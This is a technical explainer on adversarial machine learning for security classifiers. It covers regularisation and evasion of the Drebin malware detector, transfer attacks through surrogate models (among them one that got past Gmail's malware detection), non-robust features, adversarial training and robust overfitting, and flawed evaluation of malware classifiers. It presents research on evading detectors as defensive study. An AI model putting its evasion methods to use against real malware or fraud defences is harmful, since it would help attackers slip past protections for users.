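In the 2018 study, Demontis and colleagues tested more directly whether regularisation helps. They trained each type of classifier twice, once with weak and once with strong regularisation, and chose settings that gave the two versions similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

For Drebin, they trained on 30,000 apps and kept the 5,000 most informative features. They then attacked 1,000 malicious apps with full knowledge of the classifier, adding up to 30 features to each app and removing none. The threshold allowed 0.5% false alarms. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that the classifier let through:

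| Classifier | Regularisation | Unaltered | 5 added features | 10 added | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Weak | 13 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| | Strong | 12 | 27 | 56 | 95 |
| Logistic regression | Weak | 7 | 84 | 97 | 100 |
| | Strong | 7 | 57 | 90 | 100 |
| Ridge classifier | Weak | 8 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| | Strong | 8 | 34 | 92 | 100 |
| SVM with curved boundary | Weak | 5 | 49 | 73 | 91 |
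| | Strong | 8 | 17 | 34 | 75 |
| Neural network | Weak | 5 | 57 | 82 | 100 |
| | Strong | 11 | 36 | 66 | 97 |

(Logistic regression and the ridge classifier are also linear, but they use other loss functions. The curved SVM is one with a "radial basis function" kernel, which scores an input by its distance from certain training examples.)

The weakly regularised version was more vulnerable in all five pairs. With five added features, attacks on the linear SVM almost always succeeded when regularisation was weak, but only about a quarter of the time when it was stronger. With thirty, the gap shrank to five percentage points for the SVM and disappeared for logistic regression and the ridge classifier. How much regularisation protects a classifier therefore depends on how many features an attacker can add before the app stops working or looks suspicious.

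The gap in accuracy on unaltered malware varied between pairs. The strongly regularised neural network missed 11% of unaltered malicious apps, while the weakly regularised one missed 5%. A defender might prefer the weakly regularised network if most of the malware authors they face aren't trying to evade this particular classifier.

The results on images were similar. Demontis and colleagues trained the same kinds of classifiers to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images, and limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered image. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and a distance limit of 1, the linear SVM's error was 96% under weak regularisation and 19% under strong regularisation. At a limit of 5, every classifier they attacked this way had an error of 100%.

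Demontis and colleagues repeated the image experiment on ten random splits of the data, and the difference in vulnerability was statistically significant for each type of classifier. These tests provide little evidence about other datasets or about settings between the two extremes. For the neural network on digits, however, they also increased the strength of regularisation step by step, and both the gradients and the error under attack fell.

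They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms. On the digits, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients, but the weakly regularised ridge classifier and linear SVM were easier to evade. Different algorithms can put their scores on different scales, which causes the same problem as dividing all the weights by five. The choice of algorithm can matter as much as regularisation. With five added features, an attacker evaded the weakly regularised linear SVM twice as often as the weakly regularised curved one.

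### Why attacks transfer between models

An attacker who does not know the target classifier can build a surrogate, a classifier of their own that stands in for it. If an alteration that fools the surrogate also fools the target, the attack "transfers".

The derivation above also explains when this happens. An attacker with a straight-line budget moves the input along the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by approximately

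ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length measures how vulnerable the target is, and cos θ measures how well the surrogate imitates it. If the gradients point in the same direction, the attack does as much damage as one designed with full knowledge of the target. If they are 60 degrees apart, it does half as much.

An overfitted surrogate is a worse stand-in for the target because it contains chance patterns from the attacker's own sample, which the target probably lacks. On Drebin, Demontis and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.22 between surrogate and target when both were weakly regularised linear SVMs, and 0.64 when both were strongly regularised, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For neural networks, the figures were 0.52 and 0.80.

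Evasion rates followed the same pattern. When the attacker added 30 features to evade a strongly regularised linear SVM, alterations designed on a weakly regularised linear SVM succeeded 25% of the time, and those designed on a strongly regularised one succeeded 90% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the target succeeded 95% of the time. Across all twelve targets, which included two random forests, switching the surrogate from weak to strong regularisation raised the average evasion rate from 43% to 62% for linear SVM surrogates and from 58% to 62% for neural network surrogates.

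These attackers sent no queries to the target. They needed only to know its features and have data similar to its training data. Surrogates trained on a fifth as much data worked nearly as well on average. The strongly regularised linear SVM, for example, still reached an average evasion rate of 59%.

Strong regularisation therefore makes a model easier to imitate as well as harder to evade. In these experiments the second effect was larger. Averaged over all ten surrogates, adding 30 features evaded the weakly regularised linear SVM 91% of the time and the strongly regularised one 54% of the time. The strongly regularised version also did better in the other four pairs.

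Transfer works against commercial systems too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Gmail's malware detection. The researchers altered files to fool Magika, a Google neural network whose developers had said publicly that it was not designed to withstand adversarial examples. The classifier that Google runs in production also misclassified the files. Working with researchers at Gmail, the team confirmed that such malware could evade the entire detection pipeline.

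### Random forests on digits and on Drebin

Random forests were among the weakest classifiers on digits and the strongest on Drebin. The attacks in the 2018 study follow gradients, which decision trees do not have, so Demontis and colleagues tested forests only with alterations designed against other models.

On the digits, alterations of size 1 raised the forests' error from 2% to between 42% and 54%, while the other classifiers stayed below 30% under transferred attacks of that size. The trees' thresholds were very close to the values that most training images share. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and an attack that raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the answer. Such an attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold in every tree.

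On Drebin, the best transferred attack with 30 added features got only 15% of the malware past a forest, compared with 5% of unmodified malware. An attack on Drebin alters few features, and most trees in the forest probably use none of them. An attack designed for decision trees might do better, so 15% is not an upper limit. The two results also show that an engineer can't infer a classifier's resistance in one field from its resistance in another, because the danger of a steep step in the output depends on which features an attacker can change and by how much.

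### Regularisation in newer tests

The 2017 and 2018 experiments used linear models and small neural networks, with two hidden layers of at most 200 units each. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a larger network, the 18-layer ResNet18, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Weight decay, the usual form of regularisation for neural networks, gave no robustness on its own at any of the strengths tried.

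The two findings are compatible. In the older digit experiments, the advantage of strong regularisation also disappeared once the attacker's budget was large enough. ResNet18 also rescales the outputs of its layers, so weight decay can shrink many of its weights without making the whole network less sensitive to changes in its input. In that case, weight decay resembles the division by five in the malware example, after which the attacker still needed three changes.

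Engineers can also limit how closely a network fits its data by stopping training early. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) derives an upper limit on how much an attacker can change a network's output. The limit depends on the size of the initial weights and the number of passes through the training data. The paper concludes that extra passes can improve accuracy on ordinary data while reducing robustness. This agrees with the older results, but a higher upper limit does not prove that a real attack would do more damage.

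No test of regularisation on current malware or payment classifiers is as detailed as the Drebin experiments. Research on malware defences now relies more on adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on inputs altered to cause errors. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, counts adversarial training among the few defences that have consistently worked in experiments. The study's own attack also exploits transfer. It learns on a surrogate model which features to change, then uses this to choose what to change and when to query the real target.

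## Can a classifier that generalises well still be evaded?

Memorised labels and weak regularisation both leave a classifier with patterns that hold only in its training sample. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that curing overfitting would not be enough to prevent evasion, because classifiers also learn patterns that hold for new data but are easy to alter.

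Suppose fraudsters tend to charge round sums such as €500, while most shoppers pay amounts like €43.17. A scorer that treats round sums as suspicious has not overfitted, because the pattern also holds in new payments, as a test on fresh data will confirm. But a fraudster can evade this scorer by charging €497.20 instead of €500, giving up only €2.80.

### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

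Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the two classes are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when

E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

where E is the average over all inputs. It is robustly useful when the average stays positive even if the attacker makes the worst permitted alteration δ to every input:

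E[ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is "non-robust". For example, a feature that averages +0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other has a usefulness of 0.3. If an attacker can shift it by 0.1, its usefulness falls to 0.2. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, its usefulness falls to −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training takes account only of usefulness before an attack, so it does not favour robust features.

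To find out whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new classifier on images that appeared to be mislabelled:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They picked a target class for each training image and altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. A dog might become a "cat" while still looking like a dog to a person.
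3. They labelled the altered image with the target class.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second would have learned nothing useful about real images. With ten classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 10%. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photo collection:

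| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that relies on visible shapes will label dogs in the test set as cats. A classifier that labels them correctly must have learned from the slight alterations instead.

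Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data.

Non-robust features also help explain why attacks transfer. Two models trained separately on similar data probably learn many of the same useful features, and an alteration that reverses one of these features can fool both. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, the designs that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

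### Some adversarial examples are bugs after all

In one of several replies published in the online journal Distill in August 2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the alterations might add faint traces of robust features to the images. When the target classes were random, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to these traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixed target classes rule out this explanation, because the robust features then indicate the wrong class.

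In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and the model still did well on correctly labelled images. He regards the original experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that these errors can teach a second model something useful only if the first model's features predict well, which is what they had claimed.

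Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that exploit no features shared between networks. He searched for changes that fooled one network while ten others, trained on the same task from different random starting points, still classified the image correctly. His attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change, fooled its target 99.6% of the time and a new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his alterations, the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for the standard attack.

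Nakkiran also gave an example in which overfitting alone makes a classifier vulnerable. The images are all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that checks the overall brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

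Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, and Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes in a footnote. Their claim is that repairing the bugs will not make a classifier safe as long as it uses non-robust features. The distinction also matters to attackers. Someone working with a surrogate will mostly find alterations that exploit shared features, because the surrogate lacks the target's own quirks. (If both models memorised the same wrong labels, perhaps from a public malware dataset, they might share some quirks too.)

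### When the boundary is too simple

According to Sanyal and colleagues, one reason clean labels are not enough for robustness is that ordinary training tends to produce class boundaries that are too simple.

A simplified version of their example shows why. Put one class at the points (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and so on, and the other at (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and so on. The straight line halfway between the two rows separates them perfectly, but it is only about 0.35 from every point. A staircase-shaped boundary can stay 0.5 away from every point. An attacker who can move any of these points by 0.4 can always cross the line but never the staircase.

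Sanyal and colleagues prove a similar result for classes made of small discs, though their theorem guarantees an adversarial error of only 0.05% for the straight boundary. Their experiments suggest the effect can be larger. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to broader groups, they trained one network on the 100 classes and then merged its predictions into groups. It had a lower adversarial error than a network trained directly on the groups, at every attack strength they tried. Learning the finer classes probably made its boundary more detailed.

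This is compatible with the Drebin experiments, where more strongly regularised models were harder to evade. "Simpler" in those experiments meant that the score changed gradually, while here it means that the boundary has few bends. A classifier with a more complicated boundary can even have a score that changes more gradually. To score the two rows at +1 and −1, a linear classifier needs a slope of 2.8, because the rows are 0.71 apart. A curved score needs a slope of only 2, because the nearest points of opposite classes are 1 apart.

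A bent boundary does not require a richer family of rules. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. In the theorem by Sanyal and colleagues, the family with the robust boundary has a VC dimension one lower than that of straight lines.

Both findings suggest that a classifier is harder to evade when its boundary can curve but its score changes gradually. The Drebin results fit this, since the SVM with a curved boundary was harder to evade than the linear one. However, a regularisation penalty strong enough to straighten a boundary that needs to curve would make evasion easier.

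### Why robustness can need more data

Even with correct labels and a suitable family of rules, the training set may be too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, show this for two classes that are equally common. Each input has d features, and

x = y × θ + noise

where y is +1 or −1, θ is a fixed list of d numbers whose typical size is 1, and the noise in each feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), so each feature on its own says little about the class.

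A single training example is enough to classify new inputs with at most 1% error, but resisting an attacker can take far more. The reasoning, in outline, is:

1. Use the one example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight then consists of the true value from θ plus noise of size σ, and when d is large it is mostly noise.
2. On a new input, the true parts of the weights add up to a score of about d, while the noise in different features largely cancels out.
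3. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε moves each one against the sign of its weight. Nothing cancels now, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or roughly ε × d × σ. For large d this is more than the original score.
4. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n and the fall in the score to about ε × d × σ/√n. To keep this below d, n must exceed ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

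Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples, up to a constant factor, keep the adversarial error at or below 1% when ε is at most 1/4. They also prove that with fewer than ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant factor, every learning algorithm has an adversarial error of almost 50%. For large d, a hundred times as many features therefore require about ten times as many examples, and doubling the attacker's reach ε requires four times as many.

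The classifier in this model overfits even though all the labels are correct, because its weights contain noise from its particular training sample. An ordinary test doesn't reveal this because the noise cancels out on unaltered inputs. More data would fix the overfitting, but no amount would stop round sums from predicting fraud.

How many extra examples a classifier needs to be robust depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each feature to −1 or +1, the rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is enough again. Rounding works for images of digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. It would not stop a malware author who flips a yes/no feature, because that change is too large for rounding to undo.

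Schmidt and colleagues also found a large gap on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 47% on attacked test images, about 50 percentage points lower than on attacked training images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%.

Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split adversarial error into a part that depends on accuracy and a part that depends on whether the classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker alters the input. Engineers can reduce the second part without knowing the correct answer. But extra data does not always narrow the gap in ordinary error between robust and standard classifiers. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that in some simple models it can widen this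 gap at first.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on features that an attacker can reverse. Ordinary training looks for the settings θ (here the network's weights) that minimise the total loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the total loss after the worst permitted alteration of each example:

min over θ of Σ ( max over δ of loss( f(x + δ), y ) )

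The sum runs over the training examples. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum the defender. Since nobody can usually calculate the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, engineers alternate between two steps:

1. They attack each example with projected gradient descent, the method from the MNIST experiments, and keep every change within the limit ε. Ten rounds of adjustment are common.
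2. They adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples, which keep their original labels.

The extra rounds mean training takes several times as much computation, and making a classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs somewhat. In one experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, accuracy on unaltered test images was 95.25% after ordinary training, 92.77% after training against weak attacks and 81.62% after training against stronger ones.

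Adversarial training stops a network from fitting some wrong labels, but perhaps not many. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images. The adversarially trained network's prediction differed from the given label on 997 images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 of the 9,000 randomly labelled images would have had a wrong label, so the network must have memorised some 7,000 wrong labels.

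### Robust overfitting

If ordinary training goes on for longer than necessary, the test error of a neural network usually keeps falling or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, the adversarial error on test images fell to 43.2% soon after they first reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this "robust overfitting", and it occurred on every dataset they tried:

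| Dataset | Limit per pixel | Lowest adversarial error | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

(These are error rates under one particular attack, so the true adversarial error may be higher.)

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them during training and kept the version of the network that did best on them. Its adversarial error on the test images was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the best version they could have chosen. (Both figures are for a smaller network than the one in the table.)

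Early stopping also matched the gains of newer algorithms. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that many researchers considered a substantial improvement, had a reported error of 43.4%. Plain adversarial training reached 42.3% with the same network design and attack when Rice and colleagues used the best version from the training run.

The usual remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. The final error was 55.2% with a penalty on squared weights, 48.8% with random parts of the images masked, and 49.1% with pairs of images blended. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images labelled by an ordinary classifier reduced the error to 40.2%, the only clear improvement on early stopping alone.

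Larger networks also overfitted when training continued, but they had lower adversarial error, so limiting a network's size would be a poor way to prevent robust overfitting.

### Hard examples and hidden label noise

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) attribute robust overfitting to the training images that are hardest to fit. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by average loss under attack throughout training, then adversarially trained separate networks on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random and 10,000 hardest images. Robust overfitting did not occur with the easiest images, but it did with the random ones, and it was so severe with the hardest that adversarial training failed. Ordinary training still produced a useful classifier from images that were hard for that method.

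When Liu and colleagues trained a network on all the images, it fitted the easy ones first. Its loss on the hard ones fell mainly in the later stages of training, while the adversarial error on test images rose. They also estimated an upper limit on how steeply each network's output could change with its input. This limit was 39 times as high for networks trained on the hardest images as for those trained on the easiest, which suggests that fitting hard examples makes the output change more steeply, and an attacker can use this.

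Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace robust overfitting to label noise. An altered image keeps its original label, even though the alteration may have made the image more ambiguous. If altered dog images have a 10% chance of belonging to another class, labelling them all "dog" has the same effect as getting 10% of the labels wrong. They derive a lower limit on this noise. This limit grows with the size of the alterations, as long as they are small, and with the ambiguity of the original images.

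To test the idea, they altered a set of training images once and trained a network on those fixed images in the ordinary way. The network overfitted when the alterations were fairly large. Random noise, which does not push an image towards another class, caused no overfitting even when it was much larger. When they continued adversarial training for far longer than usual, a large network's adversarial error began to fall again after 1,000 passes through the data. Ordinary training on noisy labels can produce the same rise and fall in error.

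The two explanations overlap. Some of the hardest images in CIFAR-10 are ambiguous or mislabelled, and Dong and colleagues expect these images to have the most hidden noise. Both explanations predict more overfitting when the attacker's limit is larger, and they lead to similar remedies, which replace a firm label such as "dog" with probabilities based partly on the network's own predictions. In one test by Liu and colleagues, such labels raised accuracy under attack from 44.48% with their starting method to 51.17%.

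Dong and colleagues go further by explaining why altered examples become hard to fit correctly. But an example with a reliable label can also be hard to fit because it is rare, like the unusual images that adversarial training leaves unfitted.

Hidden noise can occur in fraud detection too. A fraudulent payment is still fraudulent if the criminal lowers the amount, but its features may now match those of many genuine payments. Training the model to flag it would mean fitting a label that is wrong for most payments with those features.

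Researchers have not settled the cause of robust overfitting or found a complete remedy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes another explanation, based on the features of each class, and confirms that robust overfitting is milder when the attacker can make only small changes to the input. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that researchers still treat robust overfitting separately from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model trained with a form of adversarial training that uses less compute suddenly loses almost all its robustness to stronger attacks. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), robust overfitting remains a central failure of adversarial training, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly solve.

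Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data are of good quality. But they construct these networks directly and do not show that training would find them.

### How much of evasion is overfitting?

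Overfitting explains why the network that memorised wrong labels on black and white images was so fragile, and why adversarial error on CIFAR-10 rose by eight percentage points late in training. It does not fully explain the 43.2% error at the best point in training. Too little data may account for part of that error, since the extra images helped. Non-robust features may also contribute, and they would remain with any amount of data.

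The Drebin results suggest a similar division for malware. Stronger regularisation protected the linear SVM well against five added features but hardly helped against thirty. Overfitting therefore caused much of the SVM's weakness to small changes. Harmless apps really do have the features that the attackers added, so a classifier that learns this from its data makes no statistical mistake. The features become unreliable once enough malware authors copy them, and the classifier's ordinary error then rises too.

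## Why do security classifiers do worse in use than in tests?

A malware classifier that scores 0.9 in a published test can score little more than half that on files from later years, even if no attacker has targeted it. Part of this fall occurs because both malware and harmless software change. The rest comes from flaws in the test that inflated its score. Researchers may have trained the classifier on files that would not yet have been available in real use, or tested it on a set with an unrealistic proportion of malware. They may also have collected the malware and harmless files in different ways, so that the classifier could tell them apart just by recognising where each file came from.

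### What a random split leaves out

Researchers often test classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation. They divide their files at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served as the test set. The method works well if the files are independent draws from a single distribution. But a random split puts members of nearly every malware family in both the training and test sets. A model that has memorised its training files can then recognise their relatives in the test set, so overfitting raises its score and goes undetected.

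A random train-test split also mixes samples from different years, so the classifier can train on a malware family's later members and then be tested on its earliest ones. Once deployed, it will have to classify families that did not exist during training.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "data snooping" for training with information that would not be available in practice, for example by mixing past and future files. Researchers also snoop when they consult the test set while choosing features or settings, or remove outliers using statistics from the whole collection. A detection threshold chosen on the test set fits the peculiarities of that set and may work badly on real traffic. Engineers can avoid this by tuning on separate validation data. Snooping is harder to avoid on a well-known public dataset, because researchers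 already know what works on it when they design a new method, so Arp and colleagues recommend additional tests on more recent data.

### Three conditions for a realistic test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for testing a malware classifier:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, the malware and the harmless files must date from the same time. Otherwise the classifier may separate old files from new ones, for example by looking for Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written.
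- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share that the classifier will meet in use.

They applied these conditions to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, of which 26,387 were malicious. Both teams drew on AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android apps, and kept malware at about 10% of the total. (Published and industry estimates of the real share run from 6% to 18.8%.) They trained each classifier on the apps from 2014 and tested it on each later month without retraining. The table compares the resulting average F1 with the F1 from cross-validation:

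| Classifier | Period | Cross-validation | Trained on 2014, tested on later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Drebin is the linear SVM from the regularisation experiments. DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features, and MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses patterns in how an app calls Android's functions.

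The time-ordered test can also change which classifier looks best. The neural network and Drebin performed about equally well in cross-validation on the 2014–2016 apps, but in the time-ordered test the neural network scored 0.64 and Drebin 0.58. Pendlebury and colleagues concluded that the neural network was the most robust of the three classifiers. With two more years of data, Kan and colleagues found that this advantage did not last.

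Some of the gap between the two columns may come from having fewer training examples rather than from drift. In cross-validation, each classifier trains on nine tenths of the apps from all years, while in the time-ordered test it trains on a single year's apps. The change from one test year to the next is better evidence of drift, since the training set stays the same. Drebin's average F1 was 0.72 in 2015, 0.51 in 2016, and 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. DeepDrebin's was 0.69, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.37 over the same years.

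### Area under time

The averages in the last column are values of a measure that Pendlebury and colleagues introduced, the area under time (AUT). If P(k) is the classifier's score in test period k, and there are N periods, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [ P(k) + P(k + 1) ] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. This amounts to plotting the scores, joining them with straight lines and taking the average height. Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 give (0.85 + 0.70 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70. A perfect classifier has an AUT of 1.

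The same four scores in reverse order also give 0.70, although that classifier is improving. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 give 0.70 too. A bank or antivirus company might consider the one month at 0.3 worse than a steady 0.7, because attackers can do a lot of damage in a month.

Drebin's performance varied in this way, which its four-year AUT of 0.50 doesn't show. When Kan and colleagues calculated AUT for each three-month period, it began at 0.75, stayed between 0.31 and 0.57 from the second year until late in the fourth, and fell to 0.14 in the last three months. They recommend short windows where threats change quickly.

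An average F1 score also doesn't show which kind of mistake has become more common. Over the four years, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 and its recall only 0.39. It missed 13,251 malicious apps, which is the kind of error attackers want, and raised 3,201 false alarms.

### How the share of malware changes the score

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of malware and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless files. These two rates do not depend on how common malware is, but precision and F1 do. For 100,000 files, the results are:

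| Share of files that are malicious | Malware flagged | Harmless files flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| One in ten | 9,000 | 900 | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| One in a thousand | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

The classifier tells malware from harmless files equally well in all three rows. But in the last row, an analyst who investigates its alarms finds eleven harmless files for every malicious one.

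Researchers have often tested classifiers on data with a much higher share of malware than users encounter. The paper that introduced MaMaDroid reported an F1 of up to 0.99 in a test where 86% of the apps were malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues reduced that share to 10%, they measured an F1 of 0.83 in cross-validation.

A high share of malware can even hide drift. In one of their experiments, 90% of the apps in both the training and test sets were malicious. Drebin scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 on apps from later years, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 when malware made up 10% of both sets. A program that labels every app malicious would score 0.95 on such a test, because its recall is 100% and its precision 90%. The high scores are therefore almost no evidence that the classifiers still worked.

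The condition on the class ratio applies only to the test set. Engineers may still train on extra malware if they want the classifier to miss less of it. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set from 10% to 55%, average recall rose from 0.39 to 0.54 and average precision fell from 0.75 to 0.49. The classifier caught 2,842 more malicious apps but also raised 8,852 more false alarms, and its AUT barely changed.

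Scores are also hard to compare across datasets with different class ratios. In the test data Alam and colleagues used, about 53% of the files in EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, were malicious, compared with about 7% in APIGraph, an Android dataset. A drop of 0.05 in F1 can represent quite different changes in detection in the two datasets.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature separates the classes only because of how the data was collected. Arp and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which most network attacks come from one region. A classifier trained on it may learn to flag that region's network addresses instead of learning what an attack looks like.

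Collecting more data weakens chance patterns but not a shortcut, because every new file collected in the same way has it too. Ordinary held-out data won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut also works there. It fails as soon as the inputs come from another source, unlike the non-robust features in photographs, which still predict the class of new images as long as nobody alters them.

Arp and colleagues demonstrated this with Android apps. About 80% of all apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples without regard to origin will therefore get harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from other markets. To measure the effect, they built two collections with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One also had 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets,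 and the other had 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. They trained and tested a linear SVM with Drebin's features on each collection.

The classifier detected 96.4% of the Chinese malware and 84.6% of the malware from Google Play, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app was the web address of the Google Play store, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise which market an app came from.

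An attacker can easily exploit such a feature because it has nothing to do with what the malware does. If the classifier treats a certain web address as a sign of a harmless program, he can include that address in his malware without using it. If the shortcut instead marks malware, as a range of network addresses might, he can move to another network. The malware still works after either change, whereas removing the code that steals passwords would defeat his purpose. Classifiers that rely on shortcuts also make mistakes when there is no attacker. They may flag harmless apps from an unfamiliar market and miss malware in a familiar one.

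Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, show how much a classifier can depend on such cues. They collected apps from Google Play and a group of other markets, then trained Drebin on harmless apps from one source and malware from the other. Drebin's F1 was 0.90 when the test set had the same arrangement, but fell to 0.08 when they swapped the sources. Four other classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.94 in the first test and at most 0.08 after the swap.

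Apps from different markets differ considerably even without this imbalance. When Chow and colleagues took both malware and harmless apps from Google Play, Drebin scored 0.78 on other Google Play apps and 0.27 on apps from the other markets. They recommend taking both classes from the same market and reporting results for each market separately.

Classifiers also learn shortcuts outside malware detection. Arp and colleagues examined a dataset of 39,757 pieces of source code, 10,444 of them labelled as containing a security flaw. In a sample checked by hand, certain buffer sizes (amounts of memory that a program sets aside) occurred in only one class. VulDeePecker, an existing neural network for finding such flaws, relied on artefacts of this kind, and a simple linear classifier did better on the same data. Data preparation had also removed the information needed to tell whether some pieces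 of code contained a flaw.

### Two accepted datasets, two results

A test's result can depend heavily on the choice of data even when the test meets all three TESSERACT conditions. In *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, which first appeared in June 2025, Chow and colleagues compared two datasets used in papers at leading security venues, APIGraph and the Transcendent dataset from *Transcending Transcend*. Both cover 2014 to 2018 and meet the conditions. The Transcendent dataset has the same size, period and labelling threshold as the data in the extended TESSERACT study, so it is evidently the same collection.

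Chow and colleagues trained five classifiers on one year at a time and tested each on the following year. The table gives the average AUT over the four pairs of years:

| Classifier | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
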